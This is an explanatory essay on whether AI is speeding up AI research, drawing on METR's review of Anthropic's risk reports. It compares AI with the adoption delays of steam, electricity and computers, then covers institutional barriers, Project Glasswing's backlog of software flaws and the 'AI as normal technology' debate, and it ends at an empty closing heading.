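Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments as its models improve, already included a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning roughly two years of progress in one. For most of 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not sped up its progress that much.

METR doubted early on that these statements were well supported. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Outsiders could check little of this because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"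 section* notes, the February report depended substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that Anthropic had not published.

In the public version of its next risk report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

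METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

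After the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that, on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would report in the following weeks on how fast it was progressing and where it stood under the policy.

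The answer may depend on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only AI's contribution. METR's estimate of 1.9 includes every cause. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the figure for AI alone is about 1.7, and the total would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone doubled the pace. Both 1.9 and 2.25 are within METR's confidence interval, so its data can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. The data do show that Anthropic is close enough to the threshold that its safeguards shouldn't depend on which side it is on.

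### Naam's case against an explosion

In September 2026, before METR published its findings, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's feedback loop was far too weak to cause runaway progress. He accepted that AI already helped to improve itself, and he expected progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies. He also acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be underestimating it too.

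METR's report is the strongest evidence against Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration. Naam did not have the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which make it fairly likely that the pace of progress has doubled at one leading laboratory. Even if the pace has doubled once, that is not yet runaway acceleration, so a narrower version of his claim still holds.

Naam also argued that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. METR's findings are compatible with this because they concern well-specified tasks. People at Anthropic also still do the most important parts of model training themselves, with AI's help.

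Naam also argued that laboratories need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace. METR does not contradict this either. It found that training compute was growing no faster than before, but not that Anthropic could have managed without that growth. Naam added that laboratories might need better AI just to maintain their speed. METR's evidence counts against this, because if AI caused most of the acceleration, it has more than offset the rising difficulty of research, at least for now.

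Naam claims that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues also calculated that the loop was too weak, but by much less. Their figure is 9% per ECI point and the loop needs 15%, so it has roughly 60% of the necessary strength.

### A doubled pace that does not sustain itself

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can fall well short of sustaining itself and still double the pace of progress. Suppose a laboratory's models would gain 10 points a year without any help from AI, because the company keeps buying chips and hiring people. If the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself, those 10 points improve research enough to add another 5, which add 2.5, and so on, until the total approaches 20 points a year. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but it doesn't keep accelerating,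 and it would slow down if the company stopped buying chips and hiring people.

In the model built on Jones's equation, the loop eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1 / (1 − s), where s is the loop's strength, r × m. At a strength of 0.6, progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. At a strength of 1, the multiplier has no limit and the loop sustains itself. METR's doubling is therefore about what one would expect from the September calculation.

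If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, we can use the same formula in reverse to estimate the strength of the loop from METR's figures.

| Total acceleration | Acceleration from AI alone | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.62 |

Assuming he measures it the same way, Naam's claim corresponds to a loop strength between 0.1 and 0.2, so it fits only the lowest of METR's figures. At 1.9, the loop would have to be about 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself, and even at 3 it would be too weak.

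The loop strengths in the table hold only if the pace of progress has settled. If progress was still speeding up in October 2026, the loop could be stronger than the table shows. A self-sustaining loop would also pass through a doubled pace on its way to a higher one, and METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. The loop could instead be weaker than the table shows if Anthropic simply started running many more agents during the year. That would raise the pace for a time, but the company would have to buy the inference compute to run them. The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be a pace that kept rising while the company's compute and staff stayed the same, but no frontier laboratory has tried holding both constant.

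## What steam, electricity and computers show about delay

Doubling the pace of AI research does not double the pace at which hospitals and ministries change how they work. To estimate how long that change takes, forecasters often look to earlier general-purpose technologies, above all steam, electricity and computers. People used each of them for decades before it clearly raised productivity, or output per hour of work. The delay before first use has shrunk greatly since 1800, but it is much less clear whether the delay before productivity gains has too.

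| | Steam in Britain | Electric power in US factories | Computers in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1769 (James Watt's patent) | 1879 (Edison's light bulb) | 1945 (ENIAC) |
| First commercial use | 1776 | 1882 (1883 in a factory) | 1951 |
| Majority use | Soon after 1830 | About 1920 | About 2000, in households |
| Measurable effect on productivity | From 1830–50, with a peak in 1850–70 | 1920s | 1974–90, with a surge after 1995 |

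### Steam

Watt's engine needed less than half as much coal as the Newcomen engines that had pumped water out of mines since 1712, but it still spread slowly. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that in 1800 steam supplied 35,000 horsepower in Britain and water supplied 120,000. Steam did not match water until 1830, when each supplied 160,000. By 1870 steam supplied about 90% of the country's power, but mines and cotton mills used almost half of that steam power, and farms used hardly any.

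Steam spread slowly partly because it stayed expensive. In a typical textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines used much less coal, but they needed stronger boilers, and mills could not run them profitably until the 1840s. The annual cost then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Steam also faced strong competition from water. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg point out in *A General Purpose Technology at Work* that American rivers offered cheap and abundant energy, but only to factories in places with the right landscape and climate.

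Crafts measured steam's effect with growth accounting, which divides productivity growth among its sources. He estimated the effect of more steam power per worker by multiplying its growth rate by the share of national income that came from steam engines. Between 1870 and 1910, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year and income from steam engines made up 2.2% of national income, so the extra power added 0.09 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The fall in the cost of steam power over those forty years saved the economy 1.84% of its annual output, or about 0.05 points a year, which brings steam's total contribution to 0.14 points a year.

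Steam power per worker had grown just as fast between 1800 and 1830. But steam engines accounted for only 0.4% of national income, so they added just 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. A technology can grow quickly for decades without much effect on the whole economy if it starts small enough.

The next table shows steam's contribution to British productivity growth, in percentage points a year.

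| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and steam's major effect at about 80 years. The abstract of the published version, Crafts (2004), *Steam as a general purpose technology*, describes steam's contribution as peaking about a hundred years after the invention. Railways, whose first major line opened in 1830, accounted for about two-thirds of that peak. Without them, steam's contribution would have been highest after 1870, more than a century after Watt's patent.

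These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as the gains when steam let factories cluster in cities. Crafts thinks such benefits came mostly after 1850, so counting them would make steam's effect larger but no earlier. Growth accounting also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since investors would have put their money into something else.

### Electricity

The economist Paul David made electricity the standard comparison for computers. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he asked why productivity was growing so slowly during a wave of major inventions, and looked for an answer in the history of the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. In 1900, two decades after Edison's light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to David's figures as repeated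 in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. History News Network's summary of his argument says that a thoughtful observer that year would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

Factories were the main obstacle, because their owners had built them around steam. One engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. So the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) cites estimates that turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

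At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some owners began to divide their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, so that one department could run while the rest of the factory was idle. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors this way. A few owners gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

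Factories gained more from removing the shafts than from saving energy. Devine reports that a motor for each group of machines typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal, but energy made up at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. Without the shafts, owners could place machines in the order of the work, fit more of them on the same floor, and run cranes overhead. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive had often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same machines, floor space and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so he had a reason to choose favourable reports.

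Factory owners waited because they already had steam engines and shafts that worked, and many could get the full benefit only by rebuilding. Giving each machine a separate motor also required five to seven times as much motor capacity as using one motor for the group, since each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. In the 1890s most engineers advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines. Some still defended group motors in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old shafts until 1962.

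Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the change appeared in the statistics. The growth rates come from his index of output per hour.

| Decade | Electric motors' share of machine power at the end | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–99 | Under 5% | 1.4% |
| 1899–1909 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 1909–19 | Largest source by 1920 | 1.1% |
| 1919–29 | 78% | 5.6% |

Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the 1920s, as we would expect if owners were getting more from the same buildings and machines.

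The timing supports David's explanation but doesn't prove it. Manufacturers adopted moving assembly lines in the same years, which would also have raised output, although electric motors made the lines easier to build. The table also shows no gain while electricity's share rose from under 5% to roughly half. David's account can explain this, because many of the early motors were still turning shafts. But the account would then fit almost any delay, so the reports from individual factories are important evidence that redesign raised output.

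### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Businesses had been buying computers since 1951, yet American productivity had grown more slowly since the early 1970s than it had before. Economists called this the productivity paradox.

Growth picked up after 1995. Crafts breaks this growth down by source, using estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. The figures are percentage points a year for American businesses outside farming, and "equipment" includes computers, software and telecommunications.

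| Source of growth | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers having more equipment | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More efficient production of the equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

The contribution from everything else hardly changed, so by this accounting the whole acceleration came from computers and related equipment. They had also contributed half of all productivity growth in 1974–90, when Solow could not see them in the statistics. They added 0.68 percentage points a year in that period, well above steam's peak of 0.38. Part of the difference arises because American price data count a more powerful computer as more capital. Crafts estimates that this adds nearly 0.2 points to the figure for computers, which would still be higher than steam's without it.

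*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) therefore suggests that the real paradox is why economists expected more from computers sooner. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought computers had done nothing, but it doesn't fully answer Solow. Something else was holding growth down at the same time, and people could see only total growth.

The surge is also weaker evidence of absorption than it appears. Of the 1.79 points that computers and related equipment contributed after 1995, 0.77 came from companies that made the equipment, mostly because they produced better machines for the same money. That part of the gain could appear in the national figures without any change at a bank or a hospital.

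Better evidence on users comes from individual firms. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, extra computers raised a company's output by about as much as they cost, but over five to seven years the gain was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that companies also had to make complementary investments, such as reorganising work, which took years to pay off. Economists later built this pattern of early costs and late gains into a theory called the productivity J-curve.

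Well-managed companies may both buy more computers and grow faster for other reasons, so the factor of five may overstate the computers' effect. The finding matches the history of electricity, but over a shorter period. A company that reorganised well could see large gains within a decade, long before the average company did.

### How quickly technologies reach other countries

Three histories are too few to show a trend. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) uses a much larger sample, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention. The median was 35 years, and the average is higher because of a few very slow cases. The published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives an average of 45 years.

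Comin and Hobijn inferred when each technology reached a country from how its use grew there, rather than looking up the first steamship or telephone. In their model, use grows quickly soon after a technology arrives and more slowly later, so a country where growth is still steep probably started late. They estimated that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

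Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention, with the average delay shrinking by 4.3 years for every ten years later that a technology was invented. This trend held well before computers existed, so digital technology can't be the only cause. Comin and Hobijn warn that the trend "cannot go on forever". If it did, the delay would soon reach zero. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, also found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

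Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, added mobile networks and green technologies, for a total of 31, and got 41 years. These averages hide enormous differences:

| Technology | Starting year | Average lag in years | Source |
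|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | Comin and Mestieri |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | Comin and Mestieri |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | Comin and Mestieri |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | Comin and Mestieri |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | Fink and colleagues |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | Comin and Mestieri |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | Fink and colleagues |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | Comin and Mestieri |
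| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | Fink and colleagues |

Comin and Mestieri also measured intensity of use, which is how much a country uses a technology relative to its income once the technology has arrived. Lags fell faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones, so the gap in arrival dates narrowed, but the gap in intensity widened. The average country used cotton spindles at 83% of the Western level and the internet at 47%.

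The ratio of average income in Western countries to that in the rest of the world rose from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in when technologies arrived and how intensively countries used them would together have multiplied this ratio by 2.9, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Late arrival accounted for most of this effect in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use accounted for most of it in the twentieth.

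Poorer countries can get access to a new mobile network quickly, which seems to break the pattern. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use 4G at 135% of the intensity of advanced ones, but they count everyone a 4G signal reaches, whether or not that person owns a phone that can use it. The figure is therefore little evidence of what people do with the network once they have access.

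### Applying the comparison to AI

The measured lag depends heavily on the starting date. Fink and colleagues count 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, which gives a lag of 2 years. If they had started from the invention of the mobile phone in 1973, as they did for mobile phones, the lag would have been 38 years. They count electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although companies were selling electric cars in the 1890s. Much of the contrast between fast digital and slow green technologies therefore comes from comparing product launches with early prototypes.

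AI has no obvious starting date either. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early neural network in 1958, Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI follows electricity's delay of about 40 years, its productivity gains should arrive in the early 2060s counting from ChatGPT, or around 1998 counting from Rosenblatt's demonstration. Forecasters can reduce this problem by always counting from the first commercial use of a practical version, but they still have to judge which version was practical. For computers, they could reasonably choose the first commercial machines of 1951 or the IBM PC of 1981.

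Another problem is that economists study steam, electricity and computers because they transformed whole economies. Comin and Mestieri likewise took 25 major technologies from a database of 104, choosing those with good data for both rich and poor countries. Such samples rarely include failed inventions, whose lag is in effect infinite. Even successful products can spread slowly. According to *Diffusion of new technologies* (2011), hardly anyone adopted the video recorder for several decades after its invention in 1952.

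People who use the comparison can answer that they are asking when AI will raise productivity, assuming it does, so successful technologies are the right ones to study. This is reasonable, as long as nobody also uses these cases to argue that AI will succeed, but the sample is still small.

Another kind of selection probably makes the average lags too long. Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of their estimates as implausible because those estimates dated adoption more than ten years before the invention. An imprecise method will date some adoptions much too early and others much too late. Their rule removes many of the early errors, but no similar rule removes the late ones.

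A stronger objection to the comparison is that AI reaches its users through networks and devices they already have. Factory owners in the 1900s often had to generate their own electricity, and Devine reports that their power plants supplied 60% to 70% of factory motor capacity. A hospital can try a language model with its existing computers and an internet connection. AI companies do have to build data centres, but each centre can serve customers in many countries.

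This objection is convincing for adoption but much less so for productivity. Factories that already had electric motors took decades to achieve the main gains, because their owners had to redesign the buildings. The companies that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied already had computers, yet their largest gains took five to seven years to appear. A hospital that already has a network doesn't need to install one to use AI, but it still has to reorganise its work.

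Part of the old delays was also a wait for lower prices and better designs. A horsepower of steam cost the same in 1830 as in 1800, so British mills had little reason to buy steam engines, and use grew much faster once the price fell. According to *Diffusion of new technologies*, electricity and motor vehicles took about seven decades to become ten times cheaper, and computers took 35 years. AI is improving much faster, and the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen tenfold about every two and a half years. Prices for users may not fall as fast, but if they come close, cost will delay AI far less than it delayed steam.

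Price was a smaller part of the delay with electricity. Energy was such a minor expense for most factories that even free power would have cut their costs by only a few percent. The cost of replacing buildings and equipment that still worked held owners back. Similarly, cheaper AI does not make it much cheaper to retrain staff or rewrite a hospital's procedures. Adopting AI may still be faster because an office can change its software and routines without rebuilding, but the three histories can't show how much time that saves.

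### Separate ranges for adoption and productivity

The old average adoption lag of 41 to 47 years is a poor guide to AI. The digital technologies in these studies that date from 1973 or later reached the average country in 2 to 14 years. Comin and Mestieri fitted a curve in which the lag falls by a constant percentage for each later year of invention. Extending it to a technology invented in 2020 gives a lag of 8 years in Western countries and between 9 and 10 elsewhere. This prediction is rough, because the invention date explains only about 40% of the variation in lags across all countries. AI could well spread faster than this, since it needs no new network.

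These technologies took much longer to reach majority use than to arrive in a country. Steam took more than 50 years from its first commercial use to provide most of Britain's power. Electric motors took about 37 years to provide most of the power in American factories. Computers reached half of American households about 49 years after the first commercial machine, or 19 years after the IBM PC.

The histories of electricity and computers support a range of about 15 to 45 years from first commercial use to a clear rise in national or industry-wide productivity. The upper end is the time from the first commercial computers to the productivity surge after 1995, and electricity took nearly as long, at 40 years. The lower end counts from the IBM PC, so it depends on one case and a generous choice of starting date. Steam took longer still, but Crafts attributes this to the primitive science of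 the time, which doesn't limit engineers in 2026.

Counted from the release of ChatGPT, the range runs from 2037 to 2067. Three cases can't rule out an earlier date, especially since AI's price and performance are changing faster than those of steam or electricity did. But weak productivity figures four years after the launch would be poor evidence of AI's eventual effect, because the figures for electricity and computers were just as weak at that stage.

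## Why institutions take time to absorb a capability

Most software developers were using AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Medical AI that matches doctors' accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely. Developers and hospitals can both buy capable systems, but hospitals have much more to rearrange, check and get approved before using them.

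### Redesigning the work

Suppose a doctor takes 20 minutes to write a discharge letter, which then waits two days for a signature. If AI cuts the writing to 2 minutes, the letter goes out less than 1% sooner. To gain more, the hospital has to change who signs letters and when, just as factory owners had to rearrange their machines to gain much from electric motors.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, write in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that they repeatedly see the same pattern. Earlier technology has already sped up much of the work that software can speed up, and regulation or some other outside constraint is often what slows the remaining steps.

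The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) reports that engineers often abandon AI tools that don't fit their sequence of repeated reviews and certification milestones. A manufacturer can redesign its own reviews, but it usually needs the certifying body's agreement to change the certification steps.

### Checking outputs and proving that errors are rare

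AI can do some of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic's engineers had missed all the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them, which is a useful gain, but would have missed the rest.

Rare errors take longest to rule out. If a model makes no serious mistakes in n test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hospital willing to accept one serious mistake in 10,000 letters would have to check about 30,000 letters without finding a serious mistake. At 50 letters a day, that takes 600 days, and the result strictly applies only to the version of the model tested.

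Hospitals have good reason to run their own tests. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts blog post that examines Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, quotes their example of a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, which makes hospital record systems. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool was much narrower than a language model, but a language model can also perform worse on patients and records unlike those in its tests.

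### Liability, procurement and regulation

A doctor who follows bad advice from an AI model may face a malpractice claim, so she has a reason to use the model only where she can check its advice. Fortune (2025) reports that many AI projects stall when organisations leave users to judge the outputs and manage the errors, with nobody clearly accountable. A hospital could reassure its doctors by accepting liability, but its insurer would probably want the kind of evidence that takes 600 days to collect.

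Public bodies face further delays. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the enormous cost of not modernising is now plain. Because pilots can't choose another air traffic controller, the service is under less pressure to modernise than an airline, which might lose passengers to a rival.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, describes governments as balancing "hasty adoption" against "runaway bureaucracy". A benefits office that skips its procedures may wrongly cut off people's income, while one that follows every procedure may take so long that it buys a model the supplier is about to withdraw.

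Institutions can also move slowly on purpose. Eight people interviewed for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) described inertia in their organisations, including approval processes that moved far more slowly than AI development. The study interprets this inertia partly as a way to manage risk, because staff remembered earlier digital projects that had failed.

### Skills, data and resistance

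According to the manufacturing roadmap, universities train civil and mechanical engineers to interpret simulations and physical experiments, but not AI methods. Small and medium-sized businesses, which employ about 60% of the world's workers, often have no technical staff to fill this gap. AI companies have begun to help. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. This can work well, but OpenAI needs more engineers for each customer it adds.

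Better products can remove some skill barriers much faster than training can. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply after GPT-5 began choosing automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning.

An institution's own data are harder to supply to a model than published knowledge. A model may have been trained on medical textbooks but have no information about which nursing homes accept patients at weekends, because the ward staff never wrote it down. Written records may also be hard to access. Manufacturers, for example, keep data in old systems that are expensive to connect, and they want assurance that their designs won't leak to competitors.

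People who expect to lose pay, status or interesting work may resist even a tool that works. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use it. Resistance can also be quieter, as with the many engineers who, according to the roadmap, enjoy designing things themselves and are sceptical of "creative" machines.

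Management researchers use the term absorptive capacity for an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge. Firms differ in this capacity, but also in the work they give frontier models. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that, because these models are now broadly available, differences in absorptive capacity must explain why some firms get more from them than others. It would be fairer to compare organisations that do the same kind of work with similar models.

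### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing comes close to such a comparison. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

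Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The table shows how far work on serious flaws in these projects had progressed by 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Model rated the flaw as high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked the finding | 1,752 |
| Checkers confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| Checkers also confirmed high or critical severity | 1,094 |
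| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had repaired the flaw | 75 |

The 530 findings include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Anthropic said the repair count was low because many reports were recent, maintainers sometimes repaired flaws without announcing it, and they were already overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

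Very few people maintain critical open-source software. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a review of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about 9 security reports and enquiries a month and by August 2026 received about 70. If such a team could handle 20 a month, its backlog would grow by 50 every month, and a better bug-finding model would make it grow faster.

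The backlog did not clear during the summer. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records, of which 217 (0.6%) were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Unannounced repairs would make the true share higher, but it would take thousands of them to raise it much.

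Some of the findings also wasted maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had to read all 34 published reports and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. Anthropic claimed that 94.2% of its checked findings were real. Both can be true, since a real bug isn't necessarily a security risk.

Companies repaired their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product, used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that a company can change its own code as soon as it is satisfied, while an outsider has to report a flaw privately and wait for a volunteer. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic does not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were,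 but it suggests that staffing and authority slowed the open-source repairs more than the models' limits did.

The security writer Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he calls the lack of patches "weird", objects to Anthropic withholding details, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right about other models, maintainers have a bigger problem, because many more people can send them reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that Linux's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

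In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate repairs of software flaws, and companies and foundations announced at least five similar efforts within about two months. After maintainers repair a flaw, everyone who runs the software still has to install the new version.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics miss much of the work of absorbing a technology. If hospital staff spend a month redesigning how patients are discharged, the statistics include their hours but not the better process they built. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modelled how this distorts productivity figures. While firms are building assets like the new discharge process, measured productivity is too low because the figures omit part of what the firms produce. Later the assets raise output, but because statisticians don't count them as inputs,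 productivity seems to grow faster than it does. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises steeply, like a letter J.

Suppose an insurance office has 100 staff, each producing one unit of output a year. The office buys an AI system and moves some staff from handling claims to redesigning the work. The new process makes each person handling claims 10% more productive in year 3 and 20% more productive from year 4. Assume the redesign is worth what the office spends on it, so each person working on it produces one unit a year that isn't counted in the office's output.

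| Year | Staff on redesign | Official output | Output including the redesign | Corrected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 99 | 109 | 106 |
| 4 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 116 |
| 5 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 116 |

The last column subtracts a yearly charge for using the new process, as an accountant would for a machine. Each year's charge is 10% of what the office had spent on the redesign by the start of that year. The charge begins when the process comes into use, and is 3 units in year 3 and 4 units a year after that.

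With staff fixed at 100, output also measures productivity. Official productivity falls by 20% in the first two years, then rises by 50% in the next two. Corrected productivity never falls, and it rises by only 16%.

The correction depends on the redesign being worth the staff time it took. If the new process had failed, the office would really have lost 40 years of staff time, and the official dip would have been accurate. An economist who sees only the dip can't tell a good investment from a waste. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that the absence of economy-wide gains from AI fits either slow integration or the early part of a J-curve.

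Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to US data on computer hardware and software. With the uncounted investment included, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017, a gap that had built up over many years. In the example, the official figure ends up too high because the office stops investing. The official US figure was still too low in 2017, which implies that firms were building new uncounted assets fast enough to outweigh the effect of the old ones. Businesses hardly used language models in 2017, so this result is not direct evidence about them.

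### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025, builds these delays into a general argument that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI affects the world when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
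2. People and organisations change slowly, and this limits how fast use can spread and deepen.
3. Concerns about safety slow use most where mistakes have serious consequences.
4. Better AI will not soon remove these limits, because they lie outside the AI systems.

In their newsletter's September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving rapidly.

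### A few users can matter a great deal

The first premise is true almost by definition, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, but it leaves open how many people have to use AI before it has large effects. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, argues that adoption by AI laboratories, the government and the military matters most.

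The group's example from government is US tariff policy. In April 2025, news reports suggested that officials had used AI to set tariff rates. The reports based this on weak evidence, that popular models recommended much the same formula, and the government denies it. Still, the example shows how a single session with a model could affect world trade without the government reorganising any ministry.

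The objection is much stronger for AI research, because laboratories can skip or shorten most of the steps that delay a hospital. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research does not remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. Their reply works well for hospitals, but it gives no reason to expect slow progress inside the laboratories.

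Attackers don't need wide adoption either, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their case for managing misuse therefore depends on defenders keeping up. They recommend extra help for schools, hospitals and small government agencies, and call Glasswing important but insufficient. They also doubt that the US federal government is good at coordinating such work. So the first premise, combined with slow organisations, is a reason to expect slow productivity gains, but not to expect harm to come slowly.

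### Can new firms replace slow ones?

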